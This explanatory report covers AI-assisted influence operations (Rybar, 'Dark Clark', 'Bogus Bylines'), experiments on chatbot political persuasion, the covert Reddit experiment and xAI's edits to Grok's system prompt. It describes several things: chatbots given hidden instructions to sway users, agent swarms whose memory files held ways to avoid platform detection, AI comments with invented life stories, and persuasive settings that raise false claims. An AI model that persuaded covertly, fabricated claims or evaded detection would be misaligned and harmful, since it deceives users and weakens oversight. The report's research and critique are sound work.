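"Fish Food" takes its name from Rybar, Russian for "fisherman", a network whose main Telegram channel has some 1.4 million subscribers. People linked to Rybar had ChatGPT write posts for the network's own accounts, as well as comments that appeared on accounts with no declared connection to it. On one occasion a single prompt produced seven tweets, and six different X accounts posted six of them. OpenAI compared the most and least successful:

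| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 |
| Followers of the account | Over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views per follower | About 0.25 | About 0.07 |

The same model wrote both tweets from the same instructions, so OpenAI concludes that the accounts' followings probably mattered more than the use of AI to write them. This seems right, although the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The tweets were worded differently, and OpenAI gives figures for only two of the six. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views, so something besides the number of followers also helped.

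"Stop News" allows the opposite comparison, between many pieces of content from one account. Its TikTok channel had about 1,900 followers and posted 56 videos with an AI newsreader. OpenAI found that the most viewed video had 63,300 views and the least viewed had 87. The channel's following cannot explain that gap, which presumably comes from the videos' subjects, their timing or TikTok's recommendation system.

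If views depend partly on luck, cheap production helps somewhat, because an operator who can afford fifty videos has more chances of a success than one who can afford five. But when nobody follows an account, each item's chance of success may be close to zero. LKM's thousands of articles drew little observable engagement from real audiences.

"Fish Food" also included sales proposals for election interference and other campaigns in Africa, one with an annual budget of up to $600,000. The plans involved paid publications, local agents and large events as well as social media accounts. OpenAI found no matching activity on the ground, but the proposals suggest that Rybar expected to have to pay for distribution.

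### "Dark Clark": schools, newspapers and a politician

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described "Dark Clark", the first operation the company has placed in Category Five. Dark Clark operated from Russia and targeted Latin America, including Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. It mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, but sometimes tried to influence domestic politics.

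In the operation's best-documented success, according to the operators' reports, they posed as the education authority for Lima in May 2026 and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose followers massacred Polish civilians during the Second World War, and Russian propaganda has long used him to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, adds that some schools reportedly complied and sent back photographs. The operators then said they had placed stories in the Peruvian and Polish press accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism.

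OpenAI found matching stories in both countries, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). That reaction probably explains the Category Five rating, but it does not show how many people read the stories or thought worse of Ukraine afterwards.

The operators also ran a research organisation, the Social Research Center, which said it studied relations between India and Latin America. They used the name "Mia Clark" to hire local researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The centre published more than 60 articles. Much of this was original research by employees who, as far as OpenAI can tell, did not know they were working for Russians. An organisation with real staff is much harder to recognise as a front than a website of copied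 papers like the Burke Institute's.

The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, but they did have it translate and edit texts and produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of this material circulated online, and at least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

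The reports to superiors are useful evidence, and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that they provide information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. They are also unreliable, because the operators exaggerated and took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The operators also claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's President Milei had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, which investigators had earlier linked to Politology. Politology is a successor to the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of Wagner, and Russia's foreign intelligence service reportedly now controls it. OpenAI could not tell whether Politology ran "Dark Clark" or Dark Clark's operators were taking credit for someone else's work.

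It is hard to attribute much of this reach to AI. One person with decent Spanish could have written the email to the schools, and it worked because head teachers tend to follow instructions from an education authority. The story spread because newspapers printed it and because many Poles already resented the honouring of Bandera. The model may have helped most with the forged documents, but Russian operations forged documents long before language models existed. OpenAI says both operations in its October report "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. However, OpenAI can see only what the operators did with ChatGPT, and they may have used other models too.

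### "Bogus Bylines": nearly 100 placed articles

In the second operation, people in Iran used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. It judged the work consistent with a firm running a campaign for hire, but could not identify one.

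The operators used ChatGPT to improve long English articles and to write emails pitching them to editors. They also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The same operators used the same model for both, so the difference in reach came largely from the outlets that carried the articles.

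Even the size of the articles' audience is uncertain. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. But few of an outlet's followers see any given article. Some placements also needed no approval. One persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, and Bot Mutiny points out that the section publishes readers' posts without staff review.

AI probably contributed more here than in "Dark Clark". Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. But a hundred articles over about fifteen months is fewer than seven a month, or about one a month for each byline, which a single fluent writer could manage. The model therefore probably contributed mainly good English, which an Iranian firm could previously have bought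 from a translator or editor for more money.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. It reports that operations that get into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, but partly circular if reach is measured on the Breakout Scale, where an operation is rated Category Four for getting into the media.

### Studies of what AI adds

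*Generative Propaganda* (2025), by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, compares one outlet before and after it adopted AI. This comes closer than case reports can to showing what an operation would have achieved without a model. The outlet, DC Weekly, posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian-linked propaganda network. In September 2023 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles, adding a political slant. It then published more articles, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found articles from after the change about as persuasive and credible as earlier ones.

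The site increased its output without an obvious loss of quality. But a comparison over time on one site cannot prove that AI caused all of the increase, since the operators may have had more money or new orders in the same months. The participants in the experiment had also agreed to read the articles, so it did not measure how many people would have found the site on their own.

An older experiment measured the persuasiveness of the text more directly. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write articles making the same points. They then asked 8,221 US adults whether they agreed with the central claims:

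| What people read | Share who agreed | Persuasion effect |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | |
| Article by GPT-3 | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |

The persuasion effect is the difference in agreement between people who read an article and people who read nothing. GPT-3's articles had about 83% of the effect of the original propaganda, and when a person edited the instructions or discarded the weaker articles, they were as persuasive as the originals. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so the quality of the prose is no longer much of an obstacle. The effects look large partly because people answered immediately after reading, often on subjects they knew little about. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues did not measure how many would still agree a month later.

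### Multiplying reach, effect and persistence

An operation's lasting effect depends on how many people read its material, how much it moves them and how much of the change persists. The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose that an operation's posts get 200,000 views, half of them from real people and the rest from bots:

- 200,000 views × 50% from real people = 100,000
- 100,000 × 10% who read the post rather than scroll past = 10,000 readers
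- 10,000 × a persuasion effect of 5 percentage points = 500 more people who agree
- 500 × 30% who still agree a month later = 150 people

If a better model made the text a fifth more persuasive, the effect would rise to 6 points and the result to 180 people. If the operator posted ten times as much to the same followers, many would see several posts, so the number of different readers might rise by only half, and the result would be 225. If a newspaper ran the story and 100,000 people read it, the result would be 1,500, even with the original text.

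The calculation treats all readers alike, which tends to overstate the operation's effect, because a site's readers may already agree with it, leaving little to change. Still, it shows why distribution matters so much. The two tweets from "Fish Food" differed in views by a factor of thousands, while better writing could multiply a 5-point effect by at most 20, to 100 points. To greatly increase the impact of propaganda, AI would probably have to help operators find an audience as well as write the content.

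### Could swarms of agents find their own audience?

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues warn about swarms of AI agents that work towards a shared goal. An agent is a model that acts on its own over many steps. Each agent in a swarm keeps a stable identity and a memory. The agents vary what they write, monitor how people and platforms respond, and adjust, with little human supervision.

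The main danger is a false consensus, because people often treat what others around them seem to believe as evidence. A reader might dismiss one stranger's opinion but take it seriously after hearing it from a dozen members of a hobby forum who have posted there for months and don't seem to know each other. In terms of the calculation above, AI agents posing as such members could gain followers gradually, hold conversations that may be more persuasive than an article, and repeat the message so that it lasts.

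Parts of this already exist. The MEK-aligned group shared one agent platform whose memory files held banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing every session. The Malaysian platform gave each fake account a period of ordinary-looking activity before using it. The Emirati operation had about 300 fake influencer accounts, and according to Anthropic, its internal reports called their "independence" the network's "greatest strategic asset", which is close to the logic of the swarm argument. But people still ran all of these operations, and Anthropic rated none of them above Category Three.

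Schroeder and colleagues' forecast does not rest on a field trial, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Agents need accounts, which platforms can close. The operators of the Chinese campaign against Takaichi reported losing almost 200 accounts in its first few days. Agents also compete with everybody else for limited attention, and accounts that mostly follow one another add few real readers. Varied wording makes copied text harder to spot, but accounts that share a goal may still share servers or act at the same moment, and LKM's sites did both.

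Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that the site could not check whether a post came from an agent or a person. Thousands of agents promoting a cause there may therefore all belong to one owner. Such propaganda might influence other agents, but it affects public opinion only if those agents pass it on to people.

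The failures on record are weaker evidence against swarms than they appear, because a slow-moving swarm running on open-weight models would leave no logs with OpenAI or Anthropic. Platforms would have to detect it from behaviour alone. Swarms seem plausible and worth preparing for. In the documented cases, though, the widest reach came from radio stations, newspapers and other outlets that already had an audience.

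## How a chatbot changes political opinions in conversation

A conversation with a language model changes political opinions more than an article by the same model does. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025) that a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and that a conversation with it moved people 2.9 points more. In a conversation, the model can answer objections and make more arguments.

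### How a persuasion experiment works

Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments with the same basic design. Participants first rate how much they agree with a political statement, often from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each participant to either a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement or a control group, which typically chats about something unrelated to politics. Everyone rates the statement again afterwards, and some researchers ask once more weeks or months later. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in other ways, so a difference between them at the end is probably due to the conversation.

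Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average ratings come out like this:

| | Before | Just after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 40 | 52 | 46 |
| Control group | 40 | 42 | 43 |
| Persuasion effect | | 10 | 3 |

People who talked to the persuasive chatbot moved 12 points, to 52, while the control group, which did not talk to it, moved 2 points, to 42. The persuasion effect was therefore 10 points. A month later the groups were at 46 and 43, so the effect had shrunk to 3 points, or 30% of its original size.

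An effect of 10 points on this scale is an average shift in opinion and does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved a little without many people crossing from opposition to support. Some studies do count supporters and opponents, and their percentages cannot be compared directly with average shifts.

### Voters in real elections

Voters are hard to persuade about presidential candidates because most already have firm views about them. In late summer 2024, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 US citizens exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They instructed the chatbot to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the participant's views, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study. Participants knew they were talking to an AI that would try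 to persuade them.

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University article (Waldron, 2026), reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead attributes the larger effect, of almost four points, to the pro-Trump chatbot. Waldron adds that 3.9 points is roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. That shift was seldom enough to change how anyone planned to vote.

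Lin and colleagues found much larger effects elsewhere. In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by about 10 points. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Many people there had probably thought little about psychedelics, whereas Americans had been hearing about Trump for years. About a third of the effect on American voters remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's (2025) commentary in *Nature*, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

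### AI against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled humans could do as well as AI in these conversations by comparing AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The first three experiments dealt with ten British policy questions. The best human persuaders in every group except the ordinary online workers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

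| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Persuasion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
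| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI (models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) | 6 models | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 points |

The coaching tool let the debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved slightly, but this could be due to chance. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

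The AI had a large advantage in speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, they did no better than the coached debaters. Doorstep canvassers don't have to type, so the AI's lead in text may not carry over to speech.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. This shows that the AI can change behaviour as well as survey answers, although giving away part of an unexpected £1 bonus is very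 different from changing a vote.

### What makes a model persuasive

The *Science* study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues is the main source on causes. They had 76,977 British adults hold more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers varied its instructions, its training, its knowledge of the user and the size of the model:

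| Change | Gain | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points | 8.3 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 points | 9.8 points |
| Training open-weight models to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 points (could be chance) | 7.3 points |
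| Tailoring to the user | 0.4 points | 8.5 points |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 points | 10.6 points |

Researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight persuasion strategies, and instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best. A plain request to be persuasive worked better than moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's own values, or deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion.

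That figure is a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own. A model told to supply evidence may also write at greater length or sound more confident. But other experiments also suggest that factual claims make a chatbot more persuasive. Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot became far less persuasive when they stopped it from using facts. In the contest with the debaters, the limits on length and speed cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and reduced its effect by 4.2 points.

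The number of claims is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a rise of 54%, which implies that they still made fewer than five. Yet they were as persuasive as the restricted models, which made twelve. People seem to persuade more with each claim, or to persuade partly by other means. It is also unclear why making many claims works. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that suits the listener, or listeners may take its length as a sign of a strong case.

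**Training for persuasion.** Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried two ways to make chatbots more persuasive. One was to train models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made no clear difference. The other was to train a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. The researchers count this second method as post-training, although it doesn't change the chatbot's parameters.

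According to the July 2025 preprint of the study, the scoring method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could run a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B on a laptop. Developers' ordinary post-training also matters. A later version of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August one, a bigger gain than the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

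The researchers found that tailoring arguments to the user, which many people fear, added no more than one point to a chatbot's persuasive effect, whichever method they used. They gave some models the user's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

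*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) had earlier seemed more alarming, because participants rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. But people can admire a message they already agree with without changing their minds. Tailoring may still be useful to a campaign, since gaining half a point costs almost nothing once a chatbot has the data. None of these experiments gave a model access to months of a user's private conversations, as the memory in a consumer chatbot might.

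**Model size.** When the researchers gave all models the same post-training, larger ones were more persuasive, by 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. Grok 3 was probably the largest model in the study, but the later GPT-4o was 2.7 points more persuasive.

### Why the more persuasive settings were less accurate

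In the *Science* study, an automated checker judged 81% of the models' claims to be more true than false, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell in the most persuasive settings. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* study and the one by Lin and colleagues, gave Science News a simple explanation. A model under pressure to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of good ones and fills the gap with bad ones. A combination of the most persuasive settings shows what this does to a conversation:

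- Average setting: 5.6 claims × 16% inaccurate = about 1 inaccurate claim
- Most persuasive settings: 22.5 claims × 30% inaccurate = about 7 inaccurate claims

The second chatbot moved opinion by 15.9 points overall and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Its users also heard more true claims, about 16 instead of 5, but they had no easy way to tell them from the false ones. In the later study with debaters, how much people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

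False claims do not seem to persuade better than true ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, and it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making many claims, and developers may be able to reduce it. Training on successful conversations made the open-weight models about 5 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. However, a campaign has little reason to improve accuracy if voters can't tell when claims are false.

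In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though both were told to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in the information models have learned. The models' training text may contain more false claims supporting some candidates than others, but the experiments did not test this.

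### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these experiments start with a conversation about politics. A company that wanted to sway its users secretly would have to wait for the subject to come up, or raise it without arousing suspicion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well such secret persuasion works.

Researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups used the same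 chatbot without those instructions. At the end, one of these two groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Share of people on the side argued for | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

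The first measure expresses the shift relative to the spread of people's answers, and by that measure the covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The 1-percentage-point effect is not distinguishable from zero, because its margin of error, −1.6 to 3.7, includes zero. The 21-point effect looks much larger than the AI's roughly 13 points against the debaters, mainly because it counts people who crossed the line between support and non-support. A five-point scale has four steps, so a shift of 0.49 covers about 12% of its range, which is close to the AI's result against the debaters.

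The covert effect was weak partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% of the group never saw one. The researchers had chosen basic income because it touches on jobs and money. Only 0.3% of conversations were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

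Rarity explains only part of the gap, however. The covert instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected nobody else, the effect on those who heard it was:

- 0.034 ÷ 0.51 = about 0.07 standard deviations

The effect of the covert conversations was only a fifth of that of the open conversation. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. The covert effect seems to have faded quickly, because it was larger among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, though that comparison was not randomised.

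Hidden persuasion worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In a side experiment, the researchers paid users to talk about social media with a chatbot and, in half of the cases, secretly told the chatbot to be positive about it. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant, whether planned or not, may therefore matter most when people ask about politics themselves.

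Velez and colleagues conclude that a company's chatbot would have to argue more often or more forcefully to have a large effect, and that the company would then risk discovery. Users in their study already rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. These findings are reassuring about a single change to a system prompt, but less so about a company that trains its model for persuasion or controls the sources the model uses. A one-point effect, if real, could also decide a close election if it reached enough voters.

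### What laboratory effects leave out

Most participants in these studies are paid volunteers from online panels, and they give the chatbot more attention than it would usually get. In the contest with the debaters, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Payment does not fully explain this, because participants in the *Science* study could stop after two turns without losing their fee and went on for seven on average. But they had already agreed to take part in a study, and people who would never start such a conversation may respond differently. Those who do start one unprompted are probably more interested in politics and harder to persuade.

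Laboratory participants also hear only one side. In an election, a voter who has talked to one party's chatbot will soon see the other party's advertisements or talk to its chatbot. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots could move people in either direction, so two equally persuasive chatbots with equal audiences might largely cancel out. The advantage would then go to whoever had the better model or reached more people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could also gain an advantage, because they can decide which positions their models argue for.

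Most of the effect wears off. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to 2,782 of their participants after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders or any effect on donations. The remaining 1.9 points suggest that participants had not merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. The effect of a conversation in the last week of a campaign would have less time to fade before the vote.

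Repetition might make up for the decay, and people may trust a chatbot they use every day more than a stranger in an experiment. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no clear sign that the covert effect grew over time, but this was a weak test because the subject came up so rarely. Nobody has yet shown what happens when someone willingly argues about politics with the same persuasive chatbot for months.

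### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid the artificial setting by experimenting on people who had not agreed to take part. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison writes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, after checking each comment for harmful content. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments, some of which used fake identities and invented personal stories.

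Users of the forum can mark a reply that has changed their view. Comments the AI tailored to the user's characteristics earned this mark 18% of the time, the highest rate of any version. According to iAfrica, a draft paper reported that the AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters, and that users never voiced a suspicion that a machine was writing.

These numbers are weak evidence of how persuasive AI is. The draft compared the AI's comments with other users' comments, many of which were presumably written with less effort. Inventing a life story also gives a commenter an advantage over honest ones. People who post on this forum have asked for counter-arguments, which makes them unusually open to persuasion. The experiment is better evidence that AI comments could pass as human in a well-moderated forum for four months.

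The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over. They called it "psychological manipulation", and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The main objection was that nobody had given informed consent. The researchers had falsely told the model that users had consented and donated their data. They also broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI and lied to people about who was speaking to them, sometimes on sensitive subjects.

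The researchers replied that the benefits outweighed the risks, since the public needs to know what persuasive AI could do if used maliciously. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, although the lead researcher received a warning. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post that an ethics committee had reviewed the project, which included the Reddit experiment and three other studies (Ho, 2025). 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the committee had warned that the Reddit study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish.

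Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the experiment unethical without qualification in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. The argument for secrecy is that people behave differently when they know they are being studied, but later work by Velez and colleagues weakens it. Their participants knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive content, but not what the chatbot would argue or when. The study lost some realism, but its result was more informative because it had a proper control group.

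### Testing whether influence is legitimate

None of these measurements can be used to distinguish good influence from bad. Someone who changes their mind about a tax because a chatbot explained it correctly is better informed, but the experiment records the same shift as if the chatbot had lied. The direction of the shift does not help either, because people disagree about which direction is right.

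*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging a chatbot's influence against deliberative polls, a process that most people would accept as fair. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question rival experts, and then survey them again. It counts in a chatbot's favour if it shifts opinions on the same proposals in the same directions as the polls did.

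In one experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The models were instructed to discuss policy rather than to persuade, and a control group talked about travel. The experiment used 65 proposals from four earlier polls on energy, taxes and benefits, voting reform and AI chatbots. Proposals that had gained support in those polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. The control group showed no such pattern, and the six models had very similar effects.

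The chatbot conversations barely changed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, while the deliberative polls shrank it by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this. The lack of convergence isn't necessarily a fault. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of group deliberation, notes that deliberation sometimes increases disagreement and sometimes reduces it.

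A more serious problem is that very different processes can lead to the same opinions. A chatbot that invented evidence for solar power would do well on this test if the citizens in the poll had also come to favour solar power. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a match does not show that the mechanisms are the same, and they advise developers against training models to score well on the test. The test would therefore need others alongside it, such as a check of the chatbot's claims and the repeated audits that Velez and colleagues recommend, in which outsiders send the same questions over time and look for a change in slant.

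The comparison also depends on a recent deliberative poll about the same question. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll on it. Such a poll will rarely exist for a candidate or a scandal in the final weeks of a campaign, when a persuader has the most to gain.

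## Changing the political or moral line of an assistant

The chatbots in most persuasion experiments had instructions to argue for a position. An everyday assistant usually has no such instructions, but it can still lean to one side through the arguments it includes, the sources it cites and the requests it refuses. The model's developer can change this lean, as can a company that builds a product on the model.

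### Where the tilt enters and what outsiders can see

A developer can first influence an assistant's political line by choosing its training text. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, cite evidence that this text significantly affects a model's political answers, and that models tend to share the outlook of the region and language their developers come from. Outsiders can see very little of the training text. Choosing it also gives developers only imprecise control, especially at a small company. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on conservative principles, but in a Washington Post test Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder. Arya may have learned from much the same text as its competitors.

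Post-training is more precise. David Rozado showed in *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024) that a little extra training can move a model to almost any point on the political spectrum. A company can do this without announcing it, so outsiders have to infer it by questioning the model repeatedly. Fortune (2025) reports that in 2024 one research team put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers. Metaxa and Engler, who question models weekly, found a brief rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion in September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication. Such monitoring can show that answers changed, but not whether anyone decided to change them.

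The easiest way to change an assistant's political or moral line is to edit its system prompt. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. For tweets with slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, the average rating was 2.4 when the prompt described a left-leaning user and 3.4 when it described a right-leaning one. For other tweets, the two averages were almost equal. The models were playing a part rather than advising somebody, but the experiment shows that changing one adjective in a prompt can have a large effect on a model's answers. Users can check a system prompt only if the company publishes all of it.

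A provider can also choose which sources its chatbot searches. Users can often see the links in an answer, but not the pages the chatbot found and left out.

### Grok from February to July 2025

The best-documented changes are to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers publicly on Musk's social network, X, and Musk tends to announce his plans for it. PolitiFact reported that in February 2025, X users discovered that someone had altered Grok so that it would not name Musk in answers about who spreads misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had changed the instructions without asking anyone.

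At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody at xAI changed the system prompt again. Grok then answered questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", it replied about attacks on white farmers. Chatbots normally vary their answers, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had programmed Grok to give that response, Newsday (2025) reports.

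*Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reported that Grok's replies to users included statements that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim. Chatbots can produce false accounts of their own instructions, so this was weak evidence until xAI largely confirmed it. The company said that an employee's "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent staff from changing them without review. Grok's replies also cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll that month, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not at first clarified whether the same change was responsible.

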